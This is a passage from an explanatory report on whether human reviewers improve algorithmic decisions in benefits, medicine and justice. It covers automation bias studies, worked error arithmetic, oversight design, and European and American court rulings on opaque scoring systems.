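An office could at least record how long each referee had the transcript open and how often she changed a draft. These figures would not prove that she had thought about a case, but they could give strong evidence that she had not, for example if she signed 200 drafts without opening a transcript. Nevada's plan also makes agreement easier, because a referee who agrees with the draft only has to sign it, while one who disagrees has to revise it, and the department then investigates the discrepancy.

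## How well do human reviewers correct wrong outputs, and what helps them?

A referee who signs drafts without checking them adds only a signature, even though every claimant still gets a letter with reasons in it. Her review is useful only if she would have refused to sign a bad draft. Frequent refusals don't prove that she reviews well, because she may be overturning correct outputs.

Lawmakers have mostly assumed that reviewers overturn wrong outputs. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight, including laws, bills, official guidance and court rulings. None required an agency, before using an algorithm, to test whether its staff could oversee it. Green concluded from the research of the time that people mostly cannot oversee algorithms reliably.

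### Errors corrected and errors added

Suppose an agency's software produces 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, such as "stop the payment" or "keep paying", and 50 of them are wrong. The reviewers overturn 40 per cent of the wrong outputs and 4 per cent of the right ones:

wrong outputs corrected: 50 × 0.40 = 20

right outputs spoiled: 950 × 0.04 = 38

errors after review: 50 − 20 + 38 = 68

These reviewers have some skill, since they are ten times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. The agency still ends up with more errors than if the reviewers had approved every output unread, because right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. To avoid adding errors overall, they could overturn no more than 20 of the 950 right outputs, or about 2 per cent.

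In general, if e is the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that reviewers overturn and s the share of right outputs that they overturn, review reduces the number of errors only when

c × e > s × (1 − e)

The same reviewers would reduce errors if the software were worse. If 200 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, they would correct 80 and wrongly change 32 correct ones, so errors would fall from 200 to 152. If an agency improves its software without retraining its reviewers, they may therefore start to add more errors than they remove.

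A simple count gives every error equal weight, but some may be more serious than others. Perhaps all 20 corrections save people from wrongly losing their benefits, while all 38 new errors let people keep money they should not have had. If the agency considers the first kind of mistake five times as bad as the second, the corrections prevent 100 points of harm and the new errors add 38, so the review is worth having. The agency can only find this out if it records the two kinds of error separately.

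### Accepting wrong outputs

Automation bias takes two forms. A caseworker who follows a wrong output makes an error of commission, and one who overlooks a problem because the software didn't flag it makes an error of omission. Most experiments measure only errors of commission.

One of the clearest studies is by Dratsch and colleagues, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes it. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on a standard scale of suspicion. The researchers showed them simulated suggested ratings, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

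| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists departed from about 18 per cent of the right suggestions, as the first column shows, though this has attracted less attention than the drop from the first column to the second. At the rates in the table, they would correct five or six of the 12 wrong suggestions and wrongly change about five of the 28 right ones, so they would remove about as many errors as they added. The inexperienced radiologists would correct two or three and wrongly change nearly six. With software that was wrong only 5 per cent of the time, both groups would add far more errors than they removed. The rating scale has several steps, though, so some of these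 errors may have been small disagreements that made no difference to a patient.

People sometimes accept a wrong output even when they doubt it. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot experiment with mostly nurses, found that participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. By contrast, 223 dermatologists in an earlier study relied mostly on their own judgment, whether the AI advice was right or wrong.

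Familiarity with the work may explain part of the difference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies in which experts did a task from their own job found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none. A caseworker may therefore do better than the average experiment suggests, at least if her office doesn't reward speed.

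The police, however, have made such mistakes in their own job. Green cites research on live facial recognition in London, where officers judged the software's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. In Detroit, officers arrested a man because of a match that was clearly wrong. The city's police chief later admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, so rejecting every match would nearly always have been right. Green also mentions a more encouraging case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened reports of child neglect with the help of a risk score overrode many of its errors.

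### Overturning right outputs

An experiment at ETH Zurich suggests that people can also pick the wrong outputs to change. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, who ran the experiment, summarise the results in *Putting a Human in the Loop* on Oxford Law Blogs. In autumn 2021, 292 students used short profiles to predict how people had done on a maths test. The students could get an estimate either from a statistical model or from other people. Sele and Chugunova had chosen human estimates that were almost identical to the model's for each profile.

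Students chose the model 66 per cent of the time when they could not adjust the estimate. Letting them adjust it raised this share by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. Students were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors, and when they did, they tended to change them by less.

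An agency could easily misread such a result, because the human check made the software more popular but its results worse. However, the students saw only a short profile. A caseworker who can phone the claimant or check his payslips has information the software lacks, and may well choose better.

Judges have information of that kind, but their overrides still worry Green. In several American jurisdictions, judges often rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which increased the number of people in jail. They were also often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same risk score. The judges may have seen real dangers that the software missed, which could justify some of the extra detentions but hardly explains the racial difference.

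The number of overrides is a poor measure of the quality of oversight, because anyone who judges cases separately from a formula will often disagree with it, and counting disagreements doesn't show who was right. In Dane County, commissioners setting bail departed from the printout's recommendation in 232 of the 948 cases where they saw it (24 per cent). Disagreement was only somewhat more common when the recommendation was hidden from them, at 284 of 943 cases (30 per cent).

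Some official guidance nevertheless treats routine disagreement as a sign of meaningful review. Suppose managers respond by telling staff to overturn 40 outputs in every 1,000, and the staff pick them more or less blindly. With 50 wrong outputs, they would happen to correct two and would spoil 38:

50 − 2 + 38 = 86

Green's answer is that if nobody trusts an algorithm without a large number of overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

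### Why the strengths do not add up

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts drew up a list for air traffic control of what people and machines each do well. Machines were better at repetitive work, for example, and people at improvising. Engineers came to call such lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn lawmakers against the "MABA-MABA trap", in which they see a weakness in software and add a person with the matching strength. A person and a program together form a new system, with faults that neither has alone. The person may be too slow for the software and too biased to preserve its consistency, and the software may leave her too little room to judge individual cases.

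*Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, describes a psychiatric study in which clinicians chose treatments for fictitious patients, some with a program's recommendation and some without. Both groups did about equally well overall, and both did worse than the program alone. When the program was wrong, clinicians who saw its recommendation did worse than those who had none.

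Part of the reason is what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation. An organisation buys software because it does a task better than its staff, then asks them to catch the software's mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one, and staff get less practice at making predictions once the software takes over.

Crootof and colleagues discuss the crashes of two Boeing 737 Max aircraft in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing first blamed the pilots. Investigators found that the automated flight-control system was flawed and that Boeing had misled the regulator about it. As a result, the pilots' training materials contained too little information about the system, which made its errors hard for pilots to correct. Boeing had also rejected a warning light that would have shown pilots when the system failed.

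On the American destroyer USS *John McCain*, the captain's override of a new navigation system created the danger. The system had proved prone to errors, so he used it in manual mode, as one might hope a human supervisor would. He did not know that manual mode removed several safeguards and let helmsmen transfer control without realising it. In August 2017 the ship collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died.

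Reviewers can defeat a system's purpose even when they have very little freedom to change its outputs. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, consider employment offices where managers choose the algorithm and local advisers make the final decisions. They prove that managers who ignore what the advisers will do can choose the wrong algorithm, even if advisers are allowed to change only a small fraction of the recommendations.

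In an invented example, an office has 1,000 job-seekers and 100 training places, and its managers choose software that gives 50 of the places to people who care for relatives. Advisers may change 5 per cent of the recommendations, or 50 in total. Moving a place from one person to another changes two recommendations, so the advisers can move 25 places. If they all believe that carers drop out of courses, they can cut the carers' share from 50 places to 25, while the office reports that staff followed 95 per cent of the recommendations. The advisers may be right about the carers, but the managers ought to know that they are doing this.

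Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to decide what role a human should play before requiring one. They list nine roles, including correcting errors, taking over when the software fails, giving reasons, protecting people's dignity, slowing the process down and bearing the blame. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study of consumer lending, adds handling special cases. These roles can conflict. A bank that employs someone to slow down hasty refusals should not judge her by how many files she closes in a day.

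### Judging before seeing the output

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the output, as the radiologists at Urbanside did in practice. Green considers this method promising and cites experiments in which it improved how well people and algorithms performed together. Barot offers a possible explanation. In one study, doctors followed bad advice to about the same extent whether the researchers attributed it to a person or to an AI. They may have followed it because they had not yet formed a view of their own, rather than because they were deferring to a machine.

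*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this order in an experiment with members of the American public and people from the US military academy at West Point. Participants made an identification, received advice and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched to wrong advice at a rate of 9.0 per cent, and the West Point group at 3.9 per cent. These rates are much lower than those for the mammogram readers, but the tasks were very different, so one can't attribute the whole difference to answering first.

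A first judgment also has a drawback. Barot reports that advice influences people less when it contradicts what they already think, even though it could improve their accuracy most in those cases. A caseworker who has written down "no fraud" may reject a correct score as readily as a wrong one. In the arithmetic above, the share of spoiled outputs could rise along with the share of corrections, and the agency would have to measure both to know whether it had gained anything.

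The remedy is also harder to apply to a fraud score than to an X-ray. If an office sends its caseworker only files with high scores, she knows that a file's score is high before she opens it. To get her independent judgment, the office would have to mix in files with low scores and hide each score until she had assessed the file. Reviewing the extra files would take time, but it might also reveal problems that the software had missed.

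### Time and authority to disagree

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions that an effective human overseer must meet. She must be able to change the result (causal power) and know enough to see when she should (epistemic access). She also needs self-control, which fatigue can take away, and she must want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). An office can undermine all four conditions without changing its rules.

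In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with expertise in computer science or psychology 20 minutes to check how an AI system had marked 82 exam answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they worked out where the system was strong or weak, or concentrated on borderline marks. Faas and colleagues did not set out to measure how many errors each approach caught, so participants' preference for these two approaches is only a hint that they work.

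Barot's review likewise reports that people with very little time to decide tend to follow the software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort. Under Nevada's plan for five-minute rulings on benefit appeals, reviewers would have little time, and correcting the system would take extra effort.

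Formal authority to override an output is not enough if reviewers are discouraged from using it, as happened when managers told staff to keep within 1 per cent of nH Predict's forecasts. Allegheny County requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for an override. Such a rule may stop careless overrides, but it also deters good ones. If it halved both kinds in the worked example, reviewers would correct 10 wrong outputs and spoil 19 right ones, leaving 59 errors. That is fewer than the 68 without the rule, but still more than the 50 the software made by itself. Asking caseworkers for a short reason whether they agree or disagree with the output would at least keep the form from making agreement easier.

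Proper review is expensive. An agency that has 20,000 cases a year and allows 15 minutes for each needs

20,000 × 15 ÷ 60 = 5,000 hours

or about three full-time posts, if a post provides 1,600 hours. With the error rates from the worked example, these three people would correct 400 wrong outputs and spoil 760 right ones, so the agency would be paying three salaries for 360 additional errors. If good training and access to the evidence enabled them to overturn 60 per cent of the wrong outputs and only 1 per cent of the right ones, they would correct 600 and spoil 190. The agency would then have 410 fewer errors, at a cost of about 12 hours' work each. That seems a reasonable price for preventing a family from wrongly losing its income, and a poor one for preventing a bad film recommendation.

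A simpler design gives the reviewer fewer options to choose from. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* describes systems that offer a short list of answers instead of one, with a guaranteed minimum probability that the right answer is on the list. In some tasks, people who had to choose from the list were more accurate. This might suit a doctor choosing among likely diagnoses, but it doesn't help with a yes-or-no decision, because a list containing both answers rules nothing out.

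### Logs and audits

If a caseworker records her judgment before and after seeing the output, the office gets a log of every case in which she changed her mind. The log does not rely on her remembering whether the score influenced her, which the stocking study suggests she might get wrong. She can also note what changed her mind.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists who revised their reading of a mammogram after seeing an AI system's output explained why. Their reasons for changing the rating itself were divided fairly evenly between having overlooked something the system highlighted, trusting the system more than their first judgment, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence in the rating, they usually said it was because they trusted the system.

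A benefits office could use the same categories. A log entry such as "The score made me check the March payslip" gives an appeal officer something to look up, while "I trusted the score" at least makes it clear that the caseworker deferred to the software. The log would still miss some of the software's influence. It can't show that the score made a caseworker surer of a decision she had already made, unless she also records her confidence, and it can't show why the office selected the file.

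Many offices would audit the overrides, because somebody has to explain them. An auditor who examined all 58 overrides in the worked example would find the 38 that were mistaken, but none of the 30 wrong outputs that the reviewers accepted, which are among the 942 agreements. She could expect to find about ten errors in a random sample of 300 agreements, which would take her 75 hours at 15 minutes a file. She would have to judge each file before seeing the score and the decision, or she might make the same mistakes as the reviewers.

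Planting errors is another way to measure reviewers. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends training clinicians in simulations where some of the AI system's recommendations are deliberately wrong. An office could do this with closed files whose correct outcome it already knows, and directly measure what share of wrong outputs its staff overturn and what share of right ones they wrongly change. It would need to make sure the test didn't affect real payments. Staff who knew about the test might also be more careful than usual, so the results would probably overstate their usual accuracy.

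Green also wants agencies to compare overrides by race. If caseworkers overturn high scores more often for white claimants than for Black claimants with similar files, the pattern won't be visible in any single letter.

### Oversight beyond the reviewer

Some of the choices that harm a claimant come long before a reviewer opens his file. For someone ranked 990th in Rotterdam, the city's choice to investigate the top 1,000 mattered as much as his score. He would not have learned who made that choice, or why, from an explanation of the model or from a careful caseworker.

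Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, propose keeping records that would answer such questions. They take their idea of reviewability from English administrative law, in which a court examines how an authority reached a decision as well as the decision itself. The records would cover the whole process, from commissioning the system and choosing its training data, through testing and individual decisions, to the effects on people and any later investigation. They also add "unwitting opacity" to the usual sources of opacity. It arises when the people responsible do not think to record something because they do not realise anyone will need it.

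They also warn that an agency can hide things by disclosing too much, or in a form that nobody can use. A court may need the minutes of the meeting that set the threshold, while ten million lines of server logs might only make those minutes harder to find. They do not expect claimants to study the model. The records are mainly for investigators, whom the agency or a regulator has to employ. An investigator could learn from the records, for example, that a reviewer had only four minutes for a case and that her manager had set a target.

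Green wants to move the main check earlier, before an agency adopts an algorithm. Under this approach, which Green calls institutional oversight, the agency first publishes a written justification, with evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body then decides whether to approve the algorithm. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may use only with the city council's approval.

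Some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, Green would ban outright. For the rest, the proper role of the algorithm depends on how far people can trust it and how much discretion the decision requires:

| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
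| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

When an agency plans to have people work with software, Green proposes that it test the combination, first in quick experiments with laypeople and then with practitioners, and keep monitoring it in use. This would make it harder for managers to do what Austria's employment service did, which was to praise its algorithm as objective and precise but call it only a "second opinion" when critics objected.

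The proposal assigns the burden of proof sensibly, but the tests need care. Online workers may show more automation bias than caseworkers, so an early experiment could make a good design look bad. Green's fallback in doubtful cases is also a person deciding alone, whose errors may never have been counted. A fair trial would compare the software alone, the caseworker alone and the two together on the same files.

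The most detailed recent plan for oversight is in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The paper defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely and less severe, and divides the work into three layers. One person checks single outputs in real time, another watches for patterns across many cases and can have the system changed, and a third enforces legal and contractual duties.

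They ask five questions about the people in each layer. Is the right information available to them? Can they notice the relevant signs in it? Do they interpret those signs correctly? Do they have the authority and skill to act? Could they do anything useful in time? A caseworker who sees only a score of 87 lacks the right information, so training her to interpret scores would waste money. If the software is wrong about half of all claimants from one small group, she may see two of them in a year, whereas an analyst in the second layer could see them all.

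Gaube and colleagues turned the plan into a form for documenting who oversees what, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the form revealed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the problem to the other. They have shown that the form helps people notice gaps in a design, but they have not yet shown that it reduces errors, and they list how to measure effectiveness among the unsolved problems.

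They also warn that people who rely on AI get less practice at the work and may gradually lose the expertise they need to oversee it. Better forms will not solve this problem, because a caseworker who has seen a score on every file for ten years may no longer have much of a first judgment to record. An office could slow this loss by giving its staff some files without scores. Those files would also provide the comparison that Dane County gave up.

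## What have courts and legislators accepted?

Courts and legislators have disagreed about whether a human decision-maker can make up for a system's opacity, and few laws require an office to test whether its reviewers improve decisions. An American court let a judge use a secret score because the judge was free to disregard it. European courts have barred some opaque systems, partly because no human could properly review them, and have ruled that a customer was entitled to an explanation of her credit score. But many European protections cover only decisions that software makes alone, so an organisation may be able to avoid them by adding a person.

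### A judge who was free to disregard the score

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with his COMPAS scores, which were high on all three risk scales. The report included a warning that such scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor still used the scores to argue about the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history and the risk assessment. Loomis got six years in prison and five under supervision.

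Eric Loomis argued on appeal that he could not challenge the score because its developer, Northpointe, kept the formula as a trade secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld his sentence without dissent in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The justices pointed out that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how often the police had arrested him. They said he could correct any wrong answer and argue that other facts showed the scores were mistaken.

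Being able to correct the report's data protects Loomis against a typing error but not against a bad formula. If the report counted 12 arrests when there had been only 10, he could get the number changed, but neither he nor the judge could tell whether the correction would lower his score.

The secrecy also hampered the justices. Loomis objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. He contended that the software treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared each offender with others of the same sex. The court accepted the use of sex because it made the scores more accurate, but did not establish which account was true.

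The justices attached conditions. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence is, and the score may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report containing COMPAS scores must carry written warnings that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, that some studies suggest bias against minorities, that nobody had yet validated the tool for Wisconsin, and that its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

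It is hard to see how the original sentence met these conditions. Ruling out probation partly because of a score comes very close to using the score to decide on prison. The justices relied on the trial judge's statement at a later hearing that without COMPAS the sentence "would have been exactly the same". The judge was applying the dependence test to his own decision, from memory, while Loomis was asking for a new sentence. Given the experiments with stockings and swapped photographs, such an answer deserves little weight, even if it was honest.

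Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. The other reasons for the sentence were therefore legally sufficient. The court also treated them as good evidence that the score had not decided the sentence, but that does not follow from their legal sufficiency.

Chief Justice Roggensack, one of two justices who wrote separately, clarified that judges may *consider* COMPAS but may not *rely* on it. The distinction is difficult to apply. There is no point in showing a judge a score that can never change a sentence, and when the score does change one, the sentence depends on it, even if the judge also weighed other things. Roggensack presumably meant that the score should never be enough by itself, which is a sensible rule, but it still allows the score to change the outcome of a close case.

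Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to state on the record what they thought the tool's strengths and weaknesses were. She also wrote that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet they refused to let Northpointe file a brief. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. Her criticism also applies to the warnings. A sentencing judge now learns that the score may be biased and that its weights are secret, but not how much to discount it. The judge is free to disregard the score but has no way of knowing when to do so.

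The US Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2017, so the ruling binds only the courts of Wisconsin.

### Systems too opaque for anyone to review

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), has reasoned almost in the opposite direction. An EU directive requires airlines to send booking data to a unit in each country, which compares the data with databases of wanted people and with "pre-determined criteria" to find travellers who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human-rights group challenged the scheme. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It held that criteria are not "pre-determined" if a self-learning system can change them, or their weights, without human intervention or review.

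The judges also gave a reason that concerns the human reviewer. The directive requires an officer to check every match by non-automated means. Because artificial intelligence is opaque, the judges wrote, it might be impossible to understand why a program had picked out a particular traveller. The officer's review would then be redundant, and the traveller might lose the chance of an effective remedy in court, in particular against discrimination. In Wisconsin, by contrast, the human decision-maker's discretion made up for the secrecy.

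The officer's check matters because at least five out of six people whom the automated comparison identified in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. The CJEU therefore specified what the review must involve. Governments must give reviewers clear and objective criteria for judging whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in such crimes and whether the system is discriminating. The unit must document the processing, including the human review, and may not pass on a name if the review produces no reasonable suspicion. When the officer and the software disagree, the authorities must give preference to the officer's result where appropriate.

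Travellers must also be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, so that they can decide whether to sue, but the authorities need not show them the criteria at that stage. If a case goes to court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs work. The traveller must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at risk.

The ruling's reach is uncertain because it interprets one phrase in one directive. Rotterdam's 500 decision trees, for example, did not update automatically while the city was using them, so a government could argue that such criteria are "pre-determined" even though nobody can read them. But the judges' second reason applies to a fixed model too, because it can still leave an officer unable to find out why it picked someone.

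In decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018, the French Constitutional Council reviewed a law that allowed agencies to make decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. Members of parliament objected that an agency using software that revises its own rules would not know the basis for its decisions. The Council upheld the law but agreed with much of the objection. It held that an agency must control its system, and any changes to it, well enough to explain to the person concerned, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the system to them. An agency therefore cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

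The Council also ruled that an agency may not decide by an algorithm alone if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret. An official who hears an appeal within the agency may not rely solely on the algorithm either, and a court can demand to see the algorithm's characteristics.

All these restrictions cover decisions based solely on an algorithm. If a caseworker reads the score and signs the letter, the agency can argue that they no longer apply, although she may understand the software no better than the objectors in parliament did. Under French administrative law, one duty remains even after she signs. The agency must state in its decision that it relied on an algorithm. If the person affected asks, it must also explain how and to what degree the algorithm contributed, information that the claimant's letter leaves out. Legally protected secrets are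 exempt.

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, dealt with a simpler kind of software. The education ministry had used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts after a reform in 2015. It sent some teachers to distant provinces while colleagues with lower rankings got posts they preferred, and nobody could tell them why. In two judgments in 2019, the court accepted that agencies may automate such work but treated the algorithm as an administrative rule written in mathematics. People must be able to know and understand the algorithm, so the agency has to translate the formula into the legal rule behind it. A judge must also be able to review the algorithm.

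The second judgment, in December 2019, set out three principles: that the algorithm be knowable, that it not be the only decision-maker, and that it not discriminate. Under the second principle, a human must be able to check the automated result and confirm or reject it. The Italian judges therefore required both an understandable system and a person, and did not accept either as a substitute for the other. They also dismissed trade-secret objections, reasoning that a company that supplies tools for exercising public power accepts the transparency that comes with it. That goes further than the French decision, and it seems right for software that the state has bought to make decisions about its own employees.

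### What the owner of a score has to explain

A mobile-phone operator in Austria refused CK, as the court papers call her, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating firm, rated her a poor risk. When she asked how the firm had reached that rating, it told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and it claimed that anything further was a trade secret.

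Her claim rested on Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a Viennese court appointed an expert to work out what that meant in practice. The expert wanted the firm to disclose the data it had used about CK, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. To let her check all this, the firm would also have had to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule for six months before and after hers. The Viennese court had reason for caution, since the score the firm had shown her suggested excellent credit.

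The CJEU, by contrast, held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm had *actually applied* to her data in reaching the result. Neither a complex formula alone nor a description of every step would meet this requirement, because most people could not follow either. However, it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation has to enable people to understand the decision and challenge it.

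This gives some legal backing to the method of correcting an entry and rerunning the model. It also gives CK much more than Loomis got, since Loomis could check what went into his score but not how those inputs affected it. The words "actually applied" seem to exclude a merely plausible explanation. A firm that sends its customers a list of factors generated by a second program ought to be able to show that the list matches what the model did.

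A firm with a model nobody can interpret can truthfully report that CK would have got her contract with a different address, but it may be unable to state any principle by which the address counted. The judges did not decide whether the report alone would always be enough in such cases. If it would, firms can keep using models that nobody understands, as long as they can query them. CK might be satisfied with the report if the address was wrong, but much less so if it was correct and she wanted to argue that the firm should not have used it.

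The CJEU held that neither the company nor the customer automatically wins when the company claims a trade secret. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the company must disclose the information to a court or data-protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had normally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, but the CJEU held that a country may not decide the matter in advance this way.

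The solution is an improvement even if CK never sees the formula. EU rules on trade secrets already let courts restrict who reads a document or attends a hearing, and they forbid those present to use what they learn. An expert could check the firm's explanation against the formula in private. In *Loomis*, the justices did not have the weights either, so nobody outside Northpointe could make that check. But CK would have to take the expert's word, and somebody would have to pay for an expert in a dispute over €10 a month.

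Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act creates a right that is closer to what the benefits claimant needs. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, a category that includes most systems for granting, reducing or reclaiming public benefits. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and he thinks it harms his health, safety or fundamental rights, he can demand that the organisation clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

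A human signature does not remove this right. The claimant could make the office tell him that a score of 87 had brought his file to the caseworker's desk, a fact her letter omitted. But it is doubtful whether the office also has to explain why the score was 87, so the article grants decision transparency more than system transparency. The claimant would also depend on the office to know how it had used the score and to report this honestly. The office could answer that "the score merely prompted a check", which would appear satisfactory, and only a log or an experiment could show that it was wrong.

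The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone the main duties for systems of this kind until December 2027. The delay covers the article that defines which systems are high-risk but not Article 86, so it is unclear whether a claimant can use Article 86 in the meantime.

### The trouble with "solely"

CK could demand an explanation because no human had assessed her. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions exist for contracts, for decisions that a law authorises and for people who consent. Companies that rely on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person give her view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. The right in Article 15 to learn about the logic behind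 a decision applies mainly to the same class of decisions.

This creates a perverse incentive. Imagine two offices with the same opaque software. One lets it stop payments automatically, so its claimants can demand human intervention and an account of the logic. The other pays someone to click "approve" on every case and maintains that its decisions are not solely automated. At 30 seconds a case, 20,000 cases take

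20,000 × 30 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 167 hours

a year, against the 5,000 hours that a proper review would need. If the second office's argument succeeded, its claimants would have a letter with a signature and fewer rights than their neighbours.

The CJEU dealt with a version of this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German agency that sells credit scores to banks. A woman who had failed to get a loan asked how it had calculated her score. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* reports that the agency gave her only general information and refused to disclose the variables behind her score, because they were secret. SCHUFA also argued that it had not made any decision, since the bank had refused the loan.

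If the judges had accepted this, the woman would have had no one to turn to for the logic behind her score. The bank would have been the only decision-maker, and it did not know the logic SCHUFA had used. The judges avoided this by treating SCHUFA's calculation of the score as a decision in its own right, provided that the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan to people with an insufficient score.

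*Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that the ruling places the duties in Article 22 on the scoring agency as well as the lender. It argues that the judgment concerns a particular kind of situation, so regulators and others overstate its reach when they say it will affect every provider of predictive software. This caution is fair, because a score that merely places a claimant's file in a queue for checking may not significantly affect the claimant by itself, even if the office draws strongly on it.

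The judges also did not define how strongly a decision must depend on the automated output. A lawyer could argue either way about Dane County, where the printout may have been decisive in about one in six of the cash-bail decisions that followed its recommendation. Banks nearly always refuse people with low scores, but this does not quite prove that they depend on the scores, because some of those people might have been refused on their income alone. Treating it as proof still seems acceptable for deciding whether an organisation owes someone an explanation, since only the bank could test how it would decide without the scores.

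Since SCHUFA, an organisation gains less by having a person approve every output without checking it. National courts have taken a similar approach. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement was not much more than symbolic when Uber deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, identifies an "anti-rubber-stamping principle" in such rulings and considers Article 22's qualified ban a strength. On this reading, organisations may lawfully automate decisions as long as they are transparent and do not pretend that a person made them.

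The principle helps only people who can find out how their decision was made. The claimant's letter mentions his weekend job and carries a caseworker's name. He has no reason to suspect that she spent only 30 seconds on his file, and if he does suspect it, the evidence is on her employer's computers.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) are much less hopeful in *Humanwashing*. They coined the title, by analogy with greenwashing, for the practice of mentioning a human in the loop to make a system look safer than anyone has shown it to be. They partly blame the word "solely" for this practice. They also cite a planned EU AI liability directive, since withdrawn, which would have excluded systems in which a human played a role and so encouraged companies to claim that one did.

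Wilson and colleagues overstate the legal gap when they write that the right of access applies only to solely automated decisions. That limit applies only to the right to information about the logic of such decisions. The claimant can always ask for a copy of his data, and finding a wrong figure in it may be all he needs. They are right, though, that he could learn nothing about what happened to the data afterwards.

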